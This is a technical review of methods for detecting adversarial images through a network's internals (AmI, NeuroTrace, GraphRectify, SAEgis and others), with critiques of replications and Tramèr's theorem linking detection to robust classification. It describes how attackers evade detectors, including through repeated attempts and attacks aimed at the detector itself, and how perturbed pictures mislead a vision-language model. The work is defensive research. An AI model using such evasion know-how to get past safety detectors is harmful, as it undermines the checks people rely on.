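| Feature squeezing | 23.32% | 55% |

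Ma and Ye's objection that the test set contained no clean images doesn't apply to the false-alarm rates, which were measured on clean photographs. On 1,000 photographs from another collection of celebrity faces, AmI's false-alarm rate was similar, at 8.97%. That is still high for practical use, because if 1 photograph in 100 is adversarial, only about 9% of AmI's alarms are correct.

Using only one of the two tests to choose the witnesses, or leaving out the nose witnesses, hardly changes the detection rate but doubles or triples the false alarms. The choice of witnesses therefore seems to matter mainly because it keeps the labels of clean photographs from changing. Weakening all the other neurons accounts for most of the detection and catches 89% of attacks on its own.

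Adversarial photographs may simply be easier to disturb than clean ones, which would weaken the argument that AmI works because adversarial labels lack a basis that people can recognise. Feature squeezing also relies on this difference. Tao and colleagues' results for weakening neurons include the effect of trimming the feature maps, which they don't report separately. They also don't test the same number of randomly chosen neurons as witnesses, which would show how much the link to facial features contributes. None of the attacks was adapted to the detector, and later work disputes the results.

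### Critical paths

AmI needs people to name the attributes in advance, which is practical for faces but not for 1,000 kinds of object. Two methods instead look for a path through the network, which is the small set of neurons or filters in each layer that accounts for most of the prediction.

Yulong Wang and colleagues found such paths in 2018 by attaching a gate to every filter. The gate is a number λ, zero or higher, that multiplies the filter's feature map. For each image, they search for the gates that minimise

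(difference between the gated and the original prediction) + γ × (sum of all the gates).

The first term preserves the prediction, and the second pushes as many gates as possible to zero. The constant γ sets the balance between them. The filters whose gates stay open form the critical path. A detector can then learn to distinguish clean from adversarial images using the full list of gates for each image.

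Finding the gates involves intervening on the network by turning filters up and down and rerunning it. The search adjusts all the filters together, so it can identify a set that is sufficient for the prediction, which removing filters one at a time cannot do. However, if two filters do the same job, the second term does not distinguish between them, and two similar photographs could get different gates. The search also needs many forward and backward passes for each image.

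In 2019, Yuxian Qiu and colleagues proposed a method that needs no search. It traces an "effective path" backwards from the predicted class. Each neuron's value is a sum of contributions from the previous layer, and each contribution is an earlier neuron's value times the connecting weight. The method keeps the fewest contributions that add up to at least a chosen share of the total, then repeats the step for each neuron whose contribution it kept. For example, if a neuron has a value of 10 from contributions of 6, 3, 2 and −1, a share of 0.5 keeps only the 6, and a share of 0.8 keeps the 6 and the 3.

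The detector combines the paths of many training photographs of pandas into a profile of the class. To test a new image labelled "panda", it measures how much of the image's path lies within that profile. This resembles Debbi's comparison with a prototype, but it covers every layer and uses many photographs per class instead of one.

The contributions in an effective path are computed only from activations and weights. Removing a contribution of 6 would lower the neuron's sum by exactly 6. But the contribution doesn't measure the effect on the label, because later layers could cancel the drop or other neurons could make up for it.

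### Graphs of a whole inference

CIGA (Fei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each inference, or run of the network on one input, by a graph (nodes joined by edges) of its important neurons. It finds these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the predicted class's score back through the network and divides it among the neurons roughly in proportion to their contributions. It then trains classifiers on graphs from clean images only and treats anything unusual as a possible attack. Like effective paths, the relevance scores require no interventions.

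In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores neurons with low relevance. Their graphs include every active neuron, and the edges carry the network's learned weights. They classify the graphs with a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its values using those of its neighbours, so that after a few rounds it reflects a wider part of the graph. Theirs distinguished clean from adversarial graphs with 99% accuracy, but they don't break this figure down by attack or dataset, because their main aim is to repair networks.

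The repairs do intervene. The method sets neurons that fire only on adversarial images to zero. For other suspicious neurons, it replaces the value v with

v′ = v − α(v − r),

where r is a typical value for clean images and α is between 0 and 1. (The formula as printed uses the size of v − r without its sign, which would push values below r even further away.) On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the repairs raised accuracy under FGSM from 11.1% to 64.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 84.5%. The altered neurons therefore do affect the wrong labels.

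For this network, however, Ben Hmida and colleagues repair only images that a separate detector has flagged, and they give no results for that detector. In the ResNet18 under FGSM, repairing the first layer raised accuracy only to 14.3%, while repairing a later block of layers raised it to 58.2%, so their statement that repairs to early layers help most doesn't hold there. The first layer did matter most in Islam and colleagues' vision transformers.

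### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) turns these graphs into a detector. Each filter is a node with three measurements of its feature map: the average value, the overall size and how much of the map is empty. Each edge carries a summary of the weights that connect two filters. A graph neural network updates the nodes in three rounds, averages the final values of all the nodes and returns the probability that the image is adversarial.

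Ben Hmida and Khan tested the detector on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Besides FGSM, PGD and Square, they used APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and two attacks they class as black-box, SPSA and SIT. SPSA estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, and SIT transforms blocks of the image so that an attack made for one network also fools others. For the last column below, they trained the detector on the three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and APGD) and tested it on the black-box ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the AUC and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

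| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.995, 91% | 1.000, 100% |
| PGD | 0.996, 91% | 0.999, 97% |
| APGD | 0.997, 89% | 1.000, 100% |
| Square | 0.999, 98% | 0.999, 97% |
| SPSA | 0.999, 97% | 0.998, 93% |
| SIT | 1.000, 99% | 1.000, 100% |

These results on unfamiliar attacks are far better than ML-LOO's. But the attacks were allowed an ε of up to 0.3, or about 77 grey levels out of 255, which is nearly five times the limit that Kurakin and colleagues mostly used. A change that large is visible, and simple measurements of the picture might detect it without looking inside the network.

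The test sets in the last column also seem to be tiny, since the reported accuracies, precisions and AUCs are all consistent with 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. A detector that flags none of 30 clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 10%, so the figures at a 1% false-alarm rate mean little in that column.

It is also unclear whether the graph helps detection. The edge weights come from training, so they are the same for every image. An image can affect the graph only through the measurements at the nodes and through which nodes are active enough to be included. The average graph had 2,330 nodes for each of the three attacks that Ben Hmida and Khan measured, and the number of edges varied by less than 0.2%. Most of the information must therefore be in the measurements of the feature maps. A plain classifier that read those measurements as a list might do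 just as well, but Ben Hmida and Khan leave that comparison to future work.

Their comparison with CIGA is also unequal. They report detection rates on PGD of 90.1% for CIGA and 99.75% for NeuroTrace, but the NeuroTrace figure matches the accuracy of a detector trained on all six attacks, including PGD. They describe CIGA as learning from clean images only. On FGSM the rates are almost equal, at 99.5% for CIGA and 99.75% for NeuroTrace. CIGA's lowest rate of 90% is arguably the more interesting result, given how poorly the basic IQR test did without adversarial images, but it means little without a false-alarm rate.

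Ben Hmida and Khan give the time to build a graph as 15 to 25 milliseconds per image in one part of their paper and 16 to 21 seconds in another. The longer time fits their recommendation to use the method for investigations after the event rather than live. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes.

### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that reads a network's internal values stops working when the network is replaced, because a filter in the new network has nothing to do with the filter of the same number in the old one. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep the detector by translating the new network's values into a form it can use.

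Their graph is much smaller than NeuroTrace's. It has four nodes, one for each of four stages of the network. Each node is a list of 128 numbers, which a small trained layer computes from the averages of that stage's feature maps. The edge weights depend on how similar the lists are:

weight from i to j = [max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + 1 if i = j] / (sum of the same expression over all four nodes j).

Here cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose the first node has a cosine of 0.5 with the second and 0 with the others. The expression is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first node paired with itself, so its edges have weights of 0.8 to itself, 0.2 to the second node and 0 to the rest. A graph neural network then processes the nodes, and a final layer computes the detection score.

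Unlike NeuroTrace's edges, these edges change with every image. But they measure only how similar the activity of two stages is, not whether one affects the other. Two stages could have a strong edge between them because both respond to the same fur in the image, even if changing the first would hardly alter the second.

To move the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the graph network and train new layers to compute the nodes from the new network. They also run the old network on the same image and use its nodes to correct the new ones:

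corrected node = new node + 0.1 × tanh(R(new node, old node)),

where R is a small trained network. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no number in a node can move by more than 0.1. The owner therefore has to keep running the old network alongside the new one.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train with PGD but test with attacks that also target the detector. The attacker maximises the classifier's error minus the detector's error, with ε at 8/255. The detector's error is low if it accepts the image as clean. The table gives AUCs averaged over four such attacks and, except where stated, over five amounts of training data for the new network, from 1% to 100%.

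| Test | Old detector unchanged | New detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| 1% of the training data | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| ResNet18 replaced by MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.161 | 0.819 | 0.938 |

The transferred detector beats a new one on average, most clearly when the replacement network has a different design. It does worse with very little data, although saving data would be one of the main reasons to reuse a detector. The old detector fails unless it is adapted to the new network.

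Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the old detector's AUCs below 0.5 to the mismatch between the networks. A mismatch alone should make the scores uninformative, with an AUC near 0.5. At an AUC of 0.141, the detector usually rates adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones, which is what these attacks try to achieve. The low AUCs may therefore reflect how easily an attacker can manipulate an unadapted detector more than how much the detector has forgotten.

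GraphRectify detects the one-step FGSM attack less well (AUC 0.836) than a 100-step attack (0.912). This is odd, because more steps should help an attacker evade the detector. The attacks give equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and a different balance might have been more successful.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a network stores its features in superposition, filters and neurons may be the wrong units to examine. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used on ResNet18, try to recover the features themselves. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe one that turns a layer's values x into a much longer list f and then reconstructs x from it:

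f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁),

x̂ = W₂ f + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f).

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so only a few of its entries are above zero for any given part of an image. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable thing, such as blue plumage in a model that identifies birds.

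Each entry corresponds to a direction in the original layer, so an experimenter can intervene on it. Stevens and colleagues change an entry, reconstruct the layer, add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the network. If f′ is the changed list, the layer's new values are

x′ = x + W₂(f′ − f).

Only the component along the direction of the chosen entry changes. If removing "blue plumage" makes the model name a different species, the label depended on that feature. Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings alters the predicted species as expected. They contrast this with heat maps such as Grad-CAM's, which suggest an explanation but offer no natural way to test it.

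### Counting the features that attacks activate

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses these features to protect vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. An attack on such a model alters a picture so that the model describes something else. The detector, SAEgis, uses autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on the internal values of Qwen2.5-VL-3B without any adversarial images.

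To find the features that indicate an attack, SAEgis compares 800 clean pictures with 100 adversarial ones. The model divides each picture into patches, and the score of a feature for one picture is

score = (highest value in any patch) × log(1 + number of patches where it is active).

With natural logarithms, a feature that peaks at 3 scores 2.1 if it is active in one patch and 6.2 if it is active in seven. SAEgis ranks features by their average score on adversarial pictures minus that on clean ones and keeps the top 256. For a new picture, it calculates the average number of these features active per patch. It flags the picture if this average exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of 100 clean pictures exceeded.

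The detector therefore needs adversarial pictures to choose the features but not to set the threshold. Ten adversarial pictures were enough for reasonable results in one test. The best version averages the counts from three layers. The table compares it with a similar detector that uses the layers' original values instead of sparse features, and with PIP, an earlier method that examines the model's attention pattern in response to an irrelevant question. Each cell gives the precision and the share of adversarial pictures caught, on tests with equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures.

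| Test | SAEgis | Original values | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and attack | 98%, 97% | 98%, 99% | 98%, 92% |
| New dataset | 93%, 96% | 71%, 100% | 97%, 70% |
| New attack | 99%, 96% | 99%, 97% | 98%, 83% |

The sparse features help only when the images come from a new dataset, for example medical scans instead of everyday photographs. Even there, some of the advantage may come from a better-placed threshold. In several tests, the detector that uses the original values flagged nearly every image, clean or not. Its scores might still separate clean and adversarial images, and computing the AUC would show whether they do.

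The 2% limit on false alarms doesn't hold for new datasets either. With its features and threshold chosen using medical pictures, SAEgis was tested on everyday photographs. It caught every adversarial picture from one attack, but its precision was 82%, which means it also flagged 22 of the 100 clean photographs. At that rate, if 1 picture in 100 were adversarial, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

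The tests of SAEgis on new attacks cover a narrow range. Each test chose features using an older attack and then tried to detect one of two newer attacks, which activate almost the same features in the model's first layer. SAEgis caught 83% to 98% of the adversarial images from the newer attacks using only the first layer, but 28% to 58% using only a later layer, where the model passes visual information to its language part. The paper suggests that early layers respond to fine textures, which different attacks disturb in similar ways.

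If so, SAEgis may mostly detect noise in the picture. It ranks features by correlation, so a feature scores highly if it is more active on adversarial pictures, whether or not it affects the model's answer. A feature that responds to grainy texture could rank near the top without contributing to the wrong description. It would still help to detect these attacks, but it might also respond to harmless grainy pictures and miss attacks that leave less grain.

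The intervention that Stevens and colleagues describe could settle this. An experimenter would take an adversarial picture, set the 256 features to the values they have on the original, and have the model describe the picture again. A correct description would mean that those features cause the error, and a wrong one would mean that they only change along with it.

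## Replications, informed attackers and a theoretical limit

Most of the detection rates so far come from the detectors' designers, and most of the attacks targeted only the classifier. Other researchers have re-tested AmI, the face-recognition detector, but they disagree about the results.

### The dispute over AmI

In 2018, Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial photographs. Four months later, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reported a detection rate of 0% for untargeted attacks. Carlini made adversarial images to fool only the face-recognition network, and repeated this until one happened to get past AmI. This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts. No pixel value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. Tao and colleagues' paper doesn't say how large a change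 AmI should withstand, so Carlini had to ask them for this limit.

The two figures measure different things. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 would mean that about 2.7% of attempts succeeded and 97% failed, which is compatible with a detection rate of 94% per image. Even at exactly 94%, more than half of all attackers would get an image through within 12 independent attempts. An attacker with a private copy of AmI can test images unnoticed until one gets through, but one who has to submit each image to a live system that locks them out after three alarms would usually fail.

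In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reran AmI's published code and got the low detection rates given earlier, such as 19% instead of 97% on one patch attack. They could match the published figures only by tuning β for each type of attack, where β sets how much AmI strengthens its witness neurons. They concluded that the original figures came from such tuning.

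The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Tao and colleagues report a β of 60, chosen using 100 clean photographs, and mention no separate values for particular attacks. Adjusting one setting for each attack can reproduce almost any single detection rate, so a match doesn't show how the original figure was produced. The fact that β = 8 reproduced the results for both patch attacks is slightly stronger evidence.

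The original paper's results for AmI's separate parts suggest another explanation. AmI also weakens the neurons that are not linked to facial features, and that step does not use β.

| Attack | Weakening alone, 2018 | Strengthening alone, 2018 | Both, 2023, β = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 94% | 8% | 19% |
| Patch, next target | 97% | 19% | 40% |
| Glasses, first target | 71% | 16% | 36% |
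| Glasses, next target | 76% | 19% | 44% |
| FGSM | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| BIM | 87% | 41% | 61% |

In 2018, the two parts together caught more of these attacks than weakening alone did, but in 2023 they caught far fewer. The weakening step may therefore have had less effect in the re-run, and lowering β may only have compensated for that. Ma and colleagues say they used the same code and dataset, so the reason is unclear. Comparing the two runs one step at a time would show whether the weakening step was the problem.

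Ma and colleagues also challenge Carlini's result. He had released his code but not his images, so they used the code to make 6,705 new ones. They show four that AmI missed at β = 60 but caught at β = 5, and conclude that AmI still works against his attack. But those four were selected because AmI missed them at β = 60, and nobody tried to make images that evade it at β = 5. An image selected for evading AmI at one setting may well be caught at another, even if the second setting is no harder to evade.

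They criticise Carlini for ignoring false alarms, but their own paper doesn't report how many occur at β = 5. Ma and Ye supplied counts for failed attacks in 2025. AmI flagged 92% of them at β = 5, compared with 10 out of 4,251 (0.2%) at β = 60. Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate for unaltered photographs at any of the lower settings. Unaltered photographs might be harder to disturb, but given the 92% rate, setting β to 5 probably wouldn't rescue AmI.

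The 2025 counts are little help in judging the default setting either. At β = 60, only 13 of the images had fooled the network, and AmI flagged 10 of them. Ma and Ye's detection rate of 0% for this setting is based on only the other three. At β = 5, 1,320 images had fooled the network, although β does not affect whether an image fools it. The β = 60 count covers only 4,264 of the 6,705 images. If both runs used the same images, the 2,441 missing ones include 1,307 of the 1,320 successful attacks.

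Carlini's result therefore still holds for an attacker who can keep trying against the published setting. Ma and colleagues have good evidence that the published detection rates are hard to reproduce, but they have not found a value of β at which the detector catches most attacks without many false alarms.

### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini's attacker used AmI only to check finished images. An informed attacker designs the image to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Attribution scores and the prediction both depend on the image, so an attacker can manipulate them together.

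Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten earlier detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They found that many failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the detectors. They concluded that the properties these detectors looked for were not intrinsic to adversarial images, contrary to what the designers had believed.

Debbi argues that causal reasoning should be more robust because it captures how the network reaches its decision. But the attacker's image determines both the network's internal values and the effect of removing each filter. All the attacks in Debbi's trials target the classifier alone, so they don't test his argument. He mentions that Yu and colleagues designed another detector and showed that attackers with enough access to the network's gradients could evade it.

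Yang and colleagues object to a detector that trains a second network on heat maps, because an attacker can fool both networks at once. The same concern applies to their own detector, ML-LOO, which passes its scores to a trained logistic regression. Their experiments cover known attacks, attacks with varying confidence and attacks not represented in the training images, but not attacks designed to fool ML-LOO itself. The trials of SHAP signatures described earlier also used fixed attacks.

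Most of the newer detectors that read a network's internal activity have also not been tested against an informed attacker. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues say they have not tested NeuroTrace in this way and call doing so a crucial next step. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* criticises earlier work for leaving out the strongest recent attacks. It includes two of them, but none of its three test settings involves an attacker who targets its detector, SAEgis.

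Two groups do report such tests. Bhusal and colleagues say that PASA remains competitive when the attacker knows about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an average AUC of 0.877 for GraphRectify, based entirely on attacks against both the classifier and the detector. However, the odd results described earlier suggest that a stronger attacker could do better.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

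If a detector withstood every attack up to a certain size, one could use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves.

The proof treats the original classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an image or flags it. The system is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

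- it accepts x and labels it correctly;
- it either flags or correctly labels every other image within distance ε of x.

The first condition excludes systems that flag everything. The new classifier can't flag anything, so it is robust at ε/2 only if it correctly labels every image within that distance of x.

Take a photograph of a panda on which the system is robust at ε = 8 grey levels. An attacker changes each pixel value by up to 4 levels and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier handles x̂ as follows:

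1. It runs the system on x̂ and returns the label if the system accepts the image.
2. If the system flags x̂, it searches all the images within 4 levels of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it returns a random label.

If the first step returns a label, the label is "panda", because x̂ is within 8 levels of the photograph and the system accepted it. If the system flags x̂, the search always finds something, because the original photograph is within 4 levels of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search might find a different image x′ first, but

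d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8,

where d is the distance between two images. The system accepted x′, which is also within 8 levels of the photograph, so its label must be "panda" too. The third step never happens for this photograph. The new classifier is therefore robust at 4 levels on every photograph where the system is robust at 8.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors can't turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

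Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by flagging any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. This detector also flags some clean photographs, so its accuracy on them may be no better than the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Both constructions would be far too slow to run by exhaustive search. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number levels within 4 of its current one, so the search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹.

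### What a strong detection claim implies

The new classifier would take too much computation to run, but Tramèr points out that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust even with extra computation. Standard adversarial training already achieves perfect accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. Theoretical results for a simplified task also show that greater robustness needs more data, however much computation is available. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. A claim to detect attacks at ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify correctly under attacks at ε/2.

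To compare the two, Tramèr converts published results into a minimum accuracy under attack:

accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images).

The true accuracy may be higher, because the formula counts some images twice, such as those that the classifier mislabels and the detector also flags. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 implied a more robust classifier than any known at the time. The table lists six of the 14, and the first four imply large advances.

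| Detector | Test | ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, max-norm | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, max-norm | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
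| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, max-norm | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr thinks the main reason for such high figures is that most of the designers tested only fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did test informed attacks, but these were probably weak. On MNIST, they let the attacker change a digit by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace a 3 with an ordinary picture of an 8, which no detector should flag. The detector still appeared to catch at least 95% of attacks, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%.

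Jha and colleagues' attribution-based detector does not imply a breakthrough, and neither does CausAdv's correlation test. Given VGG16's error of 29.5%, Debbi's figures for untargeted FGSM at ε = 8/255 imply a robust accuracy of at least about 22%. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30% even at 5/255, which is more than half of CausAdv's ε. CausAdv's figure is low largely because the test flags many clean photographs.

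For NeuroTrace, the formula gives a much stronger result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, NeuroTrace caught 89% of APGD images, its lowest rate when trained and tested on the same attack. Its classifier's error was about 5%. At an ε of 0.3, these figures would imply a classifier that is 83% accurate when every pixel value can change by 38 grey levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 44% accurate at 13 levels. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues don't claim such robustness, but the gap shows how far their results are from a guarantee against all attacks.

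Certified methods, which prove that no attack within a given distance can succeed, achieve similar accuracy in classification and detection when the distance for detection is twice as large. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector has 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%.

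The theorem concerns only the worst possible attack and ignores how much computation is needed. It doesn't show that the published detection rates are wrong for the attacks tested. A detector that catches most images from widely available attack software, with few false alarms, may be worth running even if an expert could evade it. The theorem also requires a proper distance between images, in which going through a third image is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of a patch's size doesn't have this property, so the result doesn't cover the patch attacks in AmI's trials. The conversion formula needs a pair of error rates at one threshold, so it can't be applied to a result reported only as an AUC.

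### What a convincing trial would report

A trial should count only successful attacks, starting from photographs that the classifier labels correctly. In Ma and Ye's data, for example, AmI flagged 93% of all the attacked images at β = 5, but most of those attacks had failed, so most of the flags were false alarms. At β = 60, it flagged 0.5% of all the images counted, but it flagged 10 of the 13 that had fooled the network.

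Evaluations should report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, with the threshold set on separate clean images. SAEgis does this with a target of 2%, but sets the threshold on only 100 images, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.6% and 7%, even on images of the same kind. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 clean images.

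Publishing the scores for individual images would also expose calculation errors. NeuroTrace's results on malware include a perfect AUC and a true-positive rate of 0% at a false-positive rate of 1%. These can't both be right, because a perfect AUC means some threshold catches every attack with no false alarms. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues warn that this true-positive rate is unreliable when the scores separate attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly.

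To test a detector fairly on unseen attacks, its designers should fix every setting beforehand and use attacks that differ in kind from those used in development. Training on one version of PGD and testing on another is too easy.

Researchers who test a detector against an informed attacker should state what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may change the image and how many attempts the attacker gets. Carlini's result suggests also reporting how many attackers get at least one image past the detector in, say, 10 or 100 attempts. The researchers should then check that their attack does at least as well with more steps or a larger ε, and that it defeats the detector completely once ε is large enough to replace the picture with another. If it doesn't, a high detection rate may only mean that the attack is weak.

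To repeat a test, other researchers need the exact settings, software versions and attacked images. Researchers could re-test AmI because Tao and colleagues published their code, but Carlini didn't release his attacked images, so Ma and colleagues couldn't check whether a lower β would have caught them. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues have released NeuroTrace's code and the graphs it produced, and they describe fixed random seeds and a packaged software environment. This should make it easier for others to run the informed attack that the team left for future work.
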